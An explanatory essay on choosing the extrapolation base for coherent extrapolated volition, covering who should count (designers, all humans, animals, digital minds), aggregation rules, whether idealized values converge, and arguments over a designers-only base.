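# Whose Volition Counts: Choosing the People and Other Beings Whose Idealized Values an AI Would Serve

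## What is an extrapolation base, and why does someone have to choose it?

An extrapolation base is the set of people, and possibly other beings, whose idealized wishes a very powerful AI would serve. In some proposals, designers tell the AI to work out what certain people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the people they wish to be, and to act on the result, instead of writing out its goals in advance. What those people would want under these conditions is called their extrapolated volition. Someone has to choose the base before the AI can extrapolate anyone's volition. It could include only the handful of people who build the system, or it could extend to every living human, the dead, people not yet born, animals, and minds that run on computers.

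The proposals assume an AI capable enough to settle a large part of the future, so membership in the base matters a great deal. Members are included directly, meaning that their own extrapolated volitions go into the result. A being outside the base has at most indirect protection, and only to the extent that members care about it. Such a being can still be a moral patient, the philosophers' term for a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake.

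### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains volition with the case of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

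Fred's volition is easy to work out when he only lacks a fact about boxes. Suppose instead that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but he is really acting out of hatred. Fred himself thinks hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror. It is harder still to work out how Fred would want an AI programmed if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI. He would need years of education to answer, and the different people he might become along the way would probably write different programs.

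Three rough measures indicate how much trust such an exercise deserves. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the volition contradicts itself, as with a man who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the exercise to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together, and it would act only where those wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the website Arbital, explains that the AI should stop people from being turned into raw material for paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that on reflection, but should not decide their pizza toppings, because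 they would still disagree about those.

Yudkowsky intends CEV as a starting procedure, not a permanent government. It runs and then gives way to whatever an extrapolated humanity would want, which might be a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. His essay offers no method for computing any of this, and the Arbital article recommends CEV only as a target for a project's second advanced AI, after a first with a much narrower task.

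### Combining many volitions

Turning billions of extrapolated volitions into one decision requires a base, a weight for each member of the base, and an aggregation rule. A member's weight is how much that member counts in the combined result, and the aggregation rule is the procedure for combining the volitions. The base and the weights are chosen separately. In a reader's comment on the Arbital article, for example, an imaginary rich woman named Carol proposes weighting people by their current influence in the world. She could keep everyone in the base and still get a result very different from one person, one vote.

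An invented case shows how aggregation rules differ. A base has 100 members of equal weight, and the AI must either keep the night sky dark or fill it with orbiting lights. Sixty members would mildly like the lights, ten care intensely about keeping the sky dark, and thirty don't mind either way.

Under majority vote, the lights go up by sixty votes to ten. The rule is attractive because it needs only each member's ranking of the options, but it ignores how strongly they prefer one option to another, and with three or more options it can fail to produce a winner. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, by the risk researcher Seth Baum (2020), gives the standard example, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785. One voter ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the last ranks C above A above B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

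Weighting agreement by strength of preference is closer to the 2004 proposal. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might yield to a strong, clear one among 10%. If each stargazer's preference is eight times as strong as that of each person who likes the lights, the totals are 80 against 60 and the sky stays dark. To favor caution, he also wanted blocking an outcome to take less agreement than steering toward one. But the rule needs a common scale for how strongly different minds prefer things, and Baum points out that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If two such people disagreed, the rule would have to treat both preferences as infinitely strong, or cap their strength and so misrepresent what they believe.

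The parliamentary model gives each volition limited bargaining power, to use on whatever matters most to that person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it for a single person torn between moral theories. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper that develops the idea, gives each theory delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it and favours proportional chances voting, in which a motion with a tenth of the votes has a one-in-ten chance of passing. When the extrapolation base is a group of people, delegates represent them instead of theories. The ten stargazers could give way on many other questions in exchange for a dark sky, which the sixty hardly mind conceding. The Arbital article similarly reassures vegans that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty could prevent it without seizing control of the AI. The outcome depends heavily on what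 happens if the bargaining breaks down, because that determines what each side can threaten.

Yudkowsky did not settle on a rule. Later in the same essay he moved his account of strength and agreement out of the core of the proposal, arguing that people who must compromise about everything will find it almost impossible to remove that requirement. All three rules apply to a list of members that has already been chosen.

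### The choices that fall to the designers

Baum divides the designers' task into standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is about whose values the AI takes into account, so it corresponds to the base. Measurement is how the AI finds out what each member of the base values. Aggregation is how it combines those values, and covers both weight and the aggregation rule.

The way designers measure people's values can change the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how cars ought to drive would save energy, and either approach could be taken to reveal her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people trade present benefits against future ones. The discount rates ranged from minus 6% a year, which values the future more than the present, to infinity, which gives the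 future no value. Extrapolation is one way to measure values, and it requires further choices, such as whether the idealized person reflects alone or with others. Who has standing also affects measurement. Nobody can interview a cow or a person not yet born, so designers would have to choose someone to speak for them.

An AI's makers cannot leave it to decide who should count, even though it will be cleverer than they are, because it would need some test of a right answer. If the test is "whatever people would want on reflection", the instruction already contains a list, namely the people whose reflections the AI consults. As Yudkowsky puts it, one cannot "bootstrap from a vacuum". Baum compares this to the history of voting rights. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to extend it.

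Let B₀ be the base that the designers supply, and E(B) the base that the members of B would choose after extrapolation. The AI can compute B₁ = E(B₀), then B₂ = E(B₁), and stop if the list no longer changes, but it cannot compute B₀. Democratic theorists face the same circularity in the boundary problem: a group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first having members. Different starting lists may also lead to different final ones, because a list may be stable merely because its members like it as it is, and this could be true of several lists. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about his procedure in general, that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might settle into different endpoints, each optimal by its own standard. The argument that a narrow base is safe because its extrapolated members would add whoever ought to be added may be called the deferral argument.

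Designers could escape the circle by not using volitions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI with the goal of doing what is morally right, whatever that turns out to be, and notes that such an AI would seem to avoid any moral failure caused by a base that is too narrow or too wide. The outcome would then depend on whether moral facts exist. In case they don't, one of Bostrom's fallbacks is CEV, which again requires a base. Baum observes that a fixed moral code raises the same problem in another form, since a rule to promote welfare has to specify whether the welfare of future generations and of the AI itself counts.

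Designers can also choose a base without noticing it, for example by training a system on the judgments of whichever people are available. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik find in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that methods for aligning AI with human values tend to rely on combining many people's values, often implicitly or indirectly.

### Who might be on the list

The newest candidates are digital minds, meaning any minds that run on a computer, whether AI systems or brain emulations. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) says that some of them might have grounds to claim moral or political status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) considers the possibility of minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. The table lists digital minds alongside the other candidates; "Bostrom"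 alone refers to *Superintelligence*.

| Candidate | Who has proposed or discussed it | Position or concern |
|---|---|---|
| The designers, or everyone who contributed to the project | Yudkowsky; Arbital | Yudkowsky: programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Arbital: contributors might get an up-or-down vote on the result |
| Living adults | Bostrom | A possible starting base, whose members would decide on expansion |
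| All living humans | Yudkowsky; Arbital | The base they propose for CEV |
| The dead | Bostrom; Arbital | Bostrom: an open question. Arbital: the living can add them if they see fit |
| Future people | Bostrom; Baum | Baum: without standing from the outset, their interests would probably get little consideration |
| Animals | Bostrom; Baum; Arbital | Baum: exclusion risks mass atrocities. Arbital: protect them through the human members who care |
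| Digital minds | Bostrom; Baum; Bostrom and Shulman; Shulman and Bostrom | Baum: easy copying could let them outvote every biological population |
| Minds elsewhere in the universe | Bostrom; Baum; Arbital | Arbital: their volitions may be utterly alien, and they are not here to object |

Baum surveys these candidates, along with plants, ecosystems and lifeless environments, without endorsing a list. He also asks whether designers should exclude murderers and psychopaths. The closest thing to a positive proposal about minds elsewhere is Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach, in which an AI follows its best estimate of what superintelligences in other parts of the universe would want it to do. Bostrom offers it as a fallback in case human values prove too hard to specify in time, not out of fairness to aliens.

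### Two starting lists

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the base as one of CEV's free parameters, which the proposal leaves open. He notes that answering "everybody" only raises further questions. He asks whether it includes embryos and fetuses, brain-dead people, and patients with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state. He also asks whether each hemisphere of a "split-brain" patient, whose two hemispheres have lost their main connection, gets its own weight, and whether that weight equals a whole brain's. He raises the question of inclusion again for the dead, people not yet born, higher animals and other sentient creatures, digital minds and extraterrestrials.

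Bostrom does not answer these questions one by one. One option, he writes, is to include only the adults alive when the creation of the AI begins, and to let an initial extrapolation from that group decide whether and how to enlarge it. He adds that there are relatively few marginal cases, so the result may not depend much on exactly where the line falls. That is plausible for fetuses or the brain-dead but much less so for children, since Baum puts the under-15s at about a quarter of humanity and an adults-only base leaves out all of them. The members may want the AI to look after those outside the base. But if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous bloc could veto protection for animals or digital minds, and Bostrom allows that the result might be "morally rotten".

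Yudkowsky starts with all existing humans and lets them decide whether to add chimpanzees in the next round. In the Arbital article, "all" includes very young children, uncontacted tribes, and any cryonics patients whom medicine could one day revive. None of these people can help or hinder an AI project. The article includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the powerless dead, because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and because their relatives might take offence. It adds that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary and therefore a natural Schelling point, an option that stands out, so people can converge on it without negotiating.

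Bostrom and Yudkowsky both begin with living humans and let those members extend the list. Both also need a snapshot date that fixes the initial membership, and anyone born after it can join only if the members admit them. They differ over children and over how to justify the boundary. Bostrom guesses that its exact position will matter little, while Yudkowsky appeals to what people now alive could accept without a fight. The commenter who invented Carol doubts that Yudkowsky's kind of justification works. Other imaginary claimants in the same comment want equal weight for every human who has ever lived, or for every creature whose volition an AI could plausibly extrapolate. The commenter thinks no option is so obvious that nobody could argue for another.

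## How much does the choice change the outcome?

Choosing which humans to include affects what the AI does only if their extrapolated volitions differ. If everyone would want the same things after learning more and thinking longer, an AI could extrapolate the volitions of a hundred designers, or of one person picked at random, and get the same result as from all of humanity. The future would look much the same, though leaving people out might still be unfair or provoke them.

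### Why idealized people might agree

Many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that people would recognize if someone pointed them out. Extrapolation should remove both sorts of mistake, just as it corrects Fred's mistake about which box holds the diamond. An advanced AI could also run billions of simulated reflections for each person, with each reflection lasting millions of years and starting from a different point.

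People can also be wrong about their own values. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky answers a critic who supposes there is a man, Bob, whose morality simply prohibits abortion. Yudkowsky replies that Bob has no direct access to what his own morality implies, so he may be mistaken about it. Bob and an opponent could therefore disagree about what looks like a basic value and still have extrapolated volitions that agree.

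Combining volitions may filter out some of the worst differences between them. Under the strength-of-agreement rule in the 2004 proposal, benevolent wishes tend to add up while hatreds tend to cancel out. Suppose a base contains two hostile nations of equal size. People in both want their own families to be healthy, and few mind if other families are healthy too, so that wish gains support across the whole base. People in each nation also want the other humiliated, but half the base opposes each wish.

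The canceling works only if the targets of a hatred are in the base. If one of the two nations is left out, the only objections to its humiliation might come from members of the other nation who dislike cruelty. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem even with a base of all living humans. If only 20% of people turned out to be nice, he wrote, the other 80% might approve a rule letting anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would not harm the voters, and its victims would not yet exist to vote against it.

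### Vladimir Putin as a test case

In the spring of 2026, users of the forum LessWrong debated how bad a single person's extrapolated volition could be. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argues that Putin's extrapolated volition would produce a far better future than an empty universe, or than a future shaped by the values of a random non-human mammal or a current language model left to itself. He allows that humans may diverge radically as they reflect, and he would rather have an AI follow his own values than Putin's.

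Habryka mainly argues that autocrats do terrible things largely because they have to buy off cronies and crush rivals to keep power. An extrapolated Putin would have no rivals to fear, and could enjoy respect, friends and a prosperous country without doing those things. Habryka also thinks that the competition for high office selects mostly for competence, and guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. Even a ruler who hated thousands of people, he argues, could torture all of them on Earth and still leave the rest of the universe to flourish. If the ruler wanted trillions of admirers, minds built purely to admire him would probably lack the capacity to suffer, just as the most efficient way to make meat would not involve a sentient cow.

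Commenters disputed nearly every step. Thane Ruthenis argued that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and considered an AI in Putin's hands worse than human extinction. Commenters also questioned whether the good part of such a future would be large. A selfish ruler might not care about populating distant galaxies, and might hoard their resources to prolong his own life and keep a small circle of people at his mercy. The terror would then be about as extensive as the flourishing. Habryka answered that most people want children and grandchildren, and that this would eventually fill the cosmos with people.

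Other critics doubted that Putin would reflect at all. They argued that he could use an obedient AI to get much better at achieving his goals without ever examining them. Habryka found it hard to imagine a man resisting all such reflection for centuries, though he conceded that most worlds in which Putin gained power would go worse than the one he was describing. The objection is serious for a dictator who controls an AI, but it is weaker against a proposal like CEV, where the designers program the AI to extrapolate the values of everyone included, whether or not they would have chosen to reflect.

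The participants' estimates ranged widely, and all were guesses. Habryka put the chance that Putin has a basic desire for torture at about 3%. The reply *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guessed that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others even once they had nothing left to fear or gain, and expected such people to be more common among the powerful. One commenter on that reply suggested that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, or perhaps 10% of those who reach power. The closest thing to data came from the same commenter, who looked informally at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure and found that about half seemed to have ruled well.

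Even if the lower guesses are right, an AI that extrapolated one randomly chosen person would be a considerable risk. The reply's author thinks a group looks safer, because its good members would want good things for everyone, and many of its callous members might not care what others got as long as they were left alone.

### Similar starts and distant ends

A person's extrapolated volition may depend on the order in which the AI makes the idealizing changes. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives the example of Hitler receiving perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he may learn that Jews did not cause what he blamed them for, and stop hating them. If the self-control comes first, he may make his hatred permanent before he learns anything, because he worries that learning will change him.

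Some readers thought the example misdescribes Hitler. They argued that if he hated Jews because of false beliefs about what they had done, he would have no reason to preserve the hatred for its own sake. Another reader pointed out that CEV is supposed to consider all the branches. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep options open wherever it could not predict how people's volitions would develop. That protects against an arbitrary choice of order, but the AI can do less on anyone's behalf as the branches disagree more. The same reader noted that the 2004 essay hardly addresses how to weigh incompatible branches.

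Differences between people raise a harder problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) starts from Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile. Two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life, where the options are few and familiar. A very powerful optimizer searches many more options, and the best one it finds for one goal may be almost worthless by the other. Yudkowsky's examples of such failures include a future that replays one perfect experience forever and one in which everyone lives in a simulation designed to give them optimal experiences.

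Carlsmith has friends who would accept futures like these. If they still accepted them on reflection, Yudkowsky's reasoning would put them in the same position, relative to Carlsmith, as an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, think in similar ways to negative utilitarians, who care chiefly about preventing suffering, and the two groups even read similar blogs. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could want different futures if their conceptions of pleasure differed slightly.

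Humans have similar bodies, genes and brain structures, and they grow up in similar ways, which might be enough for reflection to lead them to similar values. Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks plenty of people would make a much better future than one full of paperclips, and he does not conclude that only his own values can be trusted. But anyone who says that small differences in values between a human and an AI are fatal needs to explain why such differences between two humans are harmless.

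Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by asking why people agree as much as they do today. Health, wealth and freedom help with almost any goal, so people with very different ultimate aims can all want more of them. A doctor who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will recommend the same vaccine. But with the technology to redesign lives completely, the first might create undifferentiated bliss containing hardly any preferences. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are developing in different directions may still be close together and could end up far apart after much more reflection.

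How much the choice matters depends largely on whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, reflection might lead everyone to the same beliefs, but Forethought warns that those beliefs could be so strange that people would refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If they don't, any agreement would have to come from people's own starting points. People would have to decide what counts as well-being, how to trade one good against another, how much to value consistency, and how far to follow an argument that conflicts with an intuition. Each question has many possible answers, and shared human nature seems too weak to lead everyone to the same answer on all of them.

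The essay therefore doubts a common intermediate position, that humans would converge with one another while AIs and aliens would not. It suggests that either something about the world attracts many kinds of minds to the same values, or even humans will end up with different ones. The intermediate position would make choosing a base easier, because a handful of designers would be as good as all of humanity, while an arbitrary AI would still be ruled out. But Forethought assumes throughout that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value available. Habryka asks only whether a future is better than an empty one, and many human bases could meet that looser standard even if they led to very different futures.

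### What people value now, and how far discussion moves them

The largest experiment on moral differences between countries is probably the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. The groups varied in features such as size, age, sex, social status and species. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between three broad clusters of countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

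Survey evidence is mixed on whether values converge over time. Forethought cites the World Values Survey as evidence that, as societies industrialize and then move into knowledge work, their values generally shift from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. But *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, analyzed the same survey's data from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

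Deliberative polls come closer to extrapolation, because they measure opinions before and after people have learned about the issues and discussed them. Organizers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In America in One Room, which James Fishkin and colleagues ran in Texas in 2019, more than 500 registered voters took part over a long weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

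A swing of that size in a few days is a reason not to treat people's current opinions as their volitions, but it is much weaker evidence of where their idealized values would end up. Opinions on immigration policy mix values with beliefs about consequences, so participants may have changed their minds about the facts without changing their values. The Moral Machine recorded quick choices by self-selected visitors to a website, many of them young men. Reflection could erase large differences between such choices or widen small ones. Historical trends have a further weakness as evidence. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because of who industrialized first and who won the Second World War, and points out that people raised on modern values will naturally see the movement toward them as progress.

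### A concern shared by 2% of humanity and 60% of the designers

An invented case shows how much the outcome could depend on the base if idealized values differ. Suppose 2% of humanity, and 60 out of 100 designers, care strongly about leaving star systems wild, with no settlement or mining, while everyone else would mildly prefer to settle them. Suppose also that extrapolation doesn't change these proportions. If idealized humans instead converged completely, support would be the same in both groups, and the base would make no difference.

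If the base is all of humanity, the concern is voted down 98 to 2, and the AI settles every system. If the base is the designers, the concern wins the majority vote 60 to 40, and the AI leaves every system wild.

For the parliamentary model, assume that each member has ten points of bargaining power to spend across ten questions, and that the AI divides the systems in proportion to the points spent on each side. If everyone spends one point per question, 2% of systems stay wild under the human base and 60% under the designers. But the supporters of wilderness can put all ten points on this question while their opponents spread theirs evenly. Per 100 humans, two supporters then spend 20 points and 98 opponents spend 98, so wilderness gets 20/118 of the systems, or about 17%. Per 100 designers, 60 supporters spend 600 points and 40 opponents spend 40, so wilderness gets 600/640, or about 94%.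 The supporters give up any say on the other nine questions, and they would get less on this one if their opponents anticipated the move and shifted points to match.

A unanimity rule gives the same answer for both bases, but that answer depends on what happens when members disagree. In either base, supporters of protection veto settlement if the AI needs everyone's consent to settle a system, while their opponents veto protection if it needs everyone's consent to protect one.

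| Aggregation rule | Systems left wild, all humans in the base | Systems left wild, designers only |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% |
| Parliamentary shares, points spread evenly | 2% | 60% |
| Parliamentary shares, supporters concentrate their points | about 17% | about 94% |
| Unanimity needed to settle | 100% | 100% |
| Unanimity needed to protect | 0% | 0% |

When supporters of wilderness can veto settlement, the outcome is the same whether they make up 2% or 60% of the base, but it changes if there are none. If no designer had cared about wilderness, a designers-only base would have settled everything under every rule in the table, and no one in the base would have bargained for the 2% of humanity who did care.

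### What abundance can and cannot settle

Some disagreements concern only people's own lives. One person wants to live in a crowded city and another in a monastery, and a rich enough civilization can provide both. Most self-interested wants also weaken as people satisfy them, so a second house adds less to someone's life than the first. An AI that made everyone enormously wealthy could meet nearly all such wants, even if it gave some people much more weight than others.

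Having more resources doesn't reduce disagreements over what the whole future should contain. Suppose one person wants every galaxy to stay wild and another wants every galaxy full of happy minds. Doubling the number of galaxies doubles what each could gain or lose and leaves them just as opposed. Economists would call such preferences linear in resources, because each additional galaxy matters as much as the one before.

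Great wealth may even make this second kind of disagreement more prominent. Forethought reasons that once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend the rest on whatever they never get enough of. That might be helping others, but it might also be owning galaxies as collector's items, making blissful copies of themselves, or building more shrines than a rival. Billionaires' giving is weak evidence of which they would choose. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

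Trade can soften even disagreements about the whole future when people care about different parts of it. Forethought imagines one group that wants a comfortable, familiar utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The first could take the Milky Way and the second could take all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A group that prizes bliss and one that prizes wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

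The gains from bargaining shrink when people care intensely about the same thing in incompatible ways. In another of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but revere different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can strike a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, even though Bob's values look much more like hers. If most extrapolated members had precise, linear goals for the whole universe, they might gain almost nothing beyond the resources they started with. Each member's share would then depend directly on the base and the weights.

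Bargaining can also go wrong. A majority might ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who care about them made concessions. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of what trade achieves, and it leaves open whether any legal system could reliably prevent them.

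A broad base is at least more likely to include someone who will bargain for an unusual but important value. Forethought thinks that trade could still lead to a very good future even if only a small minority reached the right moral view, perhaps as few as one person in a million. At that rate, a base of eight billion people would include about 8,000 people who reached it. A team of a hundred designers, if they were typical of humanity, would have about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of including even one.

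## Would extrapolating only the designers be enough?

Suppose the people building the AI are kind and careful, and want the future to go well for everyone. If the AI extrapolated only their volitions, it would presumably look after everyone else too. Some critics of CEV have asked why designers would mix other people's volitions with their own unless they were forced to.

### The case for a base of designers

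Designers might include a stranger's volition in the extrapolation because they care about her or because they need her cooperation. If they care about her, their own extrapolated volitions already contain that concern, at whatever strength they would endorse on reflection, so including hers as well counts her twice. Needing cooperation gives them a reason to include only people who can help or hinder them.

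The deferral argument turns this into advice about where to start:

1. The designers want to do right by everyone, and they know they may be wrong about what that requires.
2. Extrapolation corrects their mistakes, so their idealized selves are better judges of who belongs in the base than they are today.
3. If everyone belongs in it, the idealized designers will see this and add everyone, and nobody will have lost anything by the delay.
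4. If adding everyone would be a mistake, the idealized designers will decline to do it, whereas an AI that started with everyone would have the mistake built in.
5. Starting with the designers therefore works out at least as well as starting with everyone, whichever turns out to be right.

Kind designers would have a reason to let others in, but a callous majority of humanity would have no reason to give up its votes. This is one reply to the possible objection to step 4 that a base of all humanity could also correct itself, by voting to shrink. Yudkowsky himself worries that a callous majority might rewrite the procedure to include only its own members.

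The argument doesn't require the designers to be especially altruistic. In a very rich future, designers who cared only slightly about strangers could still give every one of them a comfortable life. The designers also don't need an accurate picture of human values when they begin. A designer might conclude on reflection that one person's mind can be a flawed guide to what that person values, and that comparing many minds might expose the flaws in each. That designer would then have the AI study other people, which it can do without giving them votes.

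The Arbital article considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the ones to program a superintelligence. Going by their own opinions, they would have told it to fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. This is a good reason to extrapolate the builders' volitions instead of obeying their current opinions. It is less clearly a reason to extrapolate anyone else's, because Greeks who knew more and had thought longer might have lost their enthusiasm for dying in battle even if the AI extrapolated only Greeks.

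### The same reasoning about mammals

Defenders of an all-human base use the deferral argument themselves to explain why the base should leave out other animals. The Arbital article gives three replies to people who would extrapolate every mammal. One is that we could be wrong to think mammals matter morally. If we are right, our extrapolated volitions will protect them anyway, and if we are wrong, including them would make the error permanent. Another is that extrapolated animals might want things we would regret. For example, they might outvote humanity and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. The third is that, in fairness to other people, someone who wants animals protected should have to use some of her own bargaining power on it, because the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her over a neighbor who doesn't care.

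The article concedes that the replies about moral error and strange preferences work just as well against including most of humanity. The project's contributors could be wrong to think that outsiders' volitions ought to count, and if they are right, their own extrapolated volitions will bring the outsiders in. They can also care about outsiders' welfare without extrapolating them, and there might be "some spectacular horror" in what outsiders would want.

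Only the reply about fairness keeps the rest of humanity in the base, and the article's reason for excluding other mammals is political. They do not sponsor the project or allow it to go ahead, and they will not get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. This makes membership depend largely on the ability to cause trouble. A team so far ahead that nobody could stop it would have little to fear from anyone's anger. Fear of trouble also cannot explain why the article includes infants and uncontacted tribes. The article appeals to decency toward the powerless, but that would cover a chimpanzee too. Defenders of an all-human base need a moral reason that covers powerless humans and an explanation of why it stops at humans.

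Defenders of a designers-only base have a similar difficulty, because the deferral argument can also be used to exclude other designers. Suppose Ana is one of a hundred designers. She can reason about her 99 colleagues as the team reasons about humanity. If they belong in the base, her idealized self will add them, and if they don't, she is better off without them. Each colleague can reason the same way, so they end up with a hundred different proposals for a base of one. They will share the base only if they need one another's help or think it unfair to exclude a colleague. If they need help, they have the same reason to include funders, suppliers and regulators. If their reason is fairness, they have to explain why it is fair to exclude everyone else.

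### Goodwill that outsiders cannot check

Yudkowsky calls the programmers of such an AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else merely because they are the ones building it. They may be unusually good at building AI, but this doesn't show that they are better than other people at deciding what the future should contain.

In a related example from Arbital, Alice wants the AI to implement her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's, and she needs Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to agree. She can claim that morality is on her side, but so can Bob. To win them over, she would have to convince them that her extrapolated volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. But if they care about that agreement, they may as well ask the AI to extrapolate everyone. Designers would be in Alice's position if they tried to convince the public that the AI should extrapolate only the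 designers.

A supporter of the deferral argument can answer that it was about results, not about who has a right to decide, and that outsiders lose nothing if idealized designers would treat everyone well. That depends on the designers' goodwill surviving idealization. Extrapolation removes the motives a person would disown on reflection, such as Fred's hatred of Steve, and people can disown generous motives too. A designer might discover that she cared about strangers mainly because she wanted to be liked, and decide to give up both feelings. The order in which the AI makes the idealizing changes might determine whether she does. Including outsiders in the base makes their prospects depend less on her decision.

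Even if the designers' goodwill survives extrapolation, it can take different forms. Suppose the idealized designers conclude that people would be happier if they could no longer feel grief, while most outsiders, on reflection, would want to keep it. Designers who want people to be happy would have the AI remove grief, but designers who want people to have what they would choose on reflection would have it leave grief alone. Both teams are benevolent, and today they might describe their intentions in the same words. Only the second team gives outsiders anything like a vote, and the AI would have to extrapolate the outsiders to carry out that team's wishes.

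The designers are also poor judges of their own kindness, since judging themselves kind would give them control of the future. Yudkowsky discusses this in reply to a reader, Samantha Atkins, who suggested that a rare person or small group might have a much better vision than the rest of humanity, perhaps one that most people would eventually share. He answers that the AI has no standard of "better" except the one it finds in human minds. He thinks it unwise to have the AI consult whichever people consider themselves wiser and kinder. If the programmers wrote in their own definition of wisdom and had the AI search for people who met it, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He adds that if even the best people need extrapolating before anyone can trust them, the AI may as well extrapolate everyone. This last argument is less persuasive, because extrapolation might give better results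 when it starts from kinder people, even if everyone needs a great deal of it.

When he considers whether most of humanity is callous, he asks the reader, "of course you're not a bastard, right?" Nearly everyone who imagines a decent minority overruling a callous majority imagines being in the minority. He is also wary of programmers who keep trying out starting points for the AI until one gives results they like. If extrapolating humanity turned out badly, he would let them try something else, such as an idealized generic human or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. But he would allow only about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and he would call it gerrymandering if they looked for a solution that suited them especially well. Designers who extrapolate only themselves because they expect to like the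 outcome are open to the same charge.

Outsiders have no good way to check any of this, because nobody can observe a person's extrapolated volition. They can watch how the designers behave, but people who need funding, colleagues and legal protection have good reasons to behave well, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they would do without those constraints. *SIAI CV critique*, a reply to the 2004 essay, prefers an AI that keeps interacting with humanity over one that works out a final collective volition in advance. People could then object to results as they saw them. But this would help outsiders only if the AI gave weight to their objections, and under a designers-only base it would do so only as far as the designers wanted.

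An AI that extrapolated all of humanity would also be hard to check, since nobody could verify billions of extrapolations by hand. But outsiders would have less to take on trust. They would need to know that the AI followed the rule its makers had announced, which they might learn by inspecting its design and training. If the AI extrapolated only its designers, outsiders would also need to know what kind of people a hundred strangers would become.

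### Advice to a hostile team

Yudkowsky's main answer to designers who trust themselves is a test anyone can carry out. He begins with Dennis, a man who thinks he ought to own the world and objects that CEV is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asks third parties whether they want him to listen to Dennis, and warns them that he will delete their own names from any advice before he reads it. Each of them might prefer to own the world, but they cannot ask for that, and none of them gains by giving it to Dennis, so their best advice is to ignore demands like his.

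Yudkowsky then applies the test to himself. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry that their own errors might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew, much like Yudkowsky, who was building the same machine. One proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there. The others object that he would never agree, and that he might misread the book if he did. They need advice general enough to save a person from mistakes he cannot see in himself.

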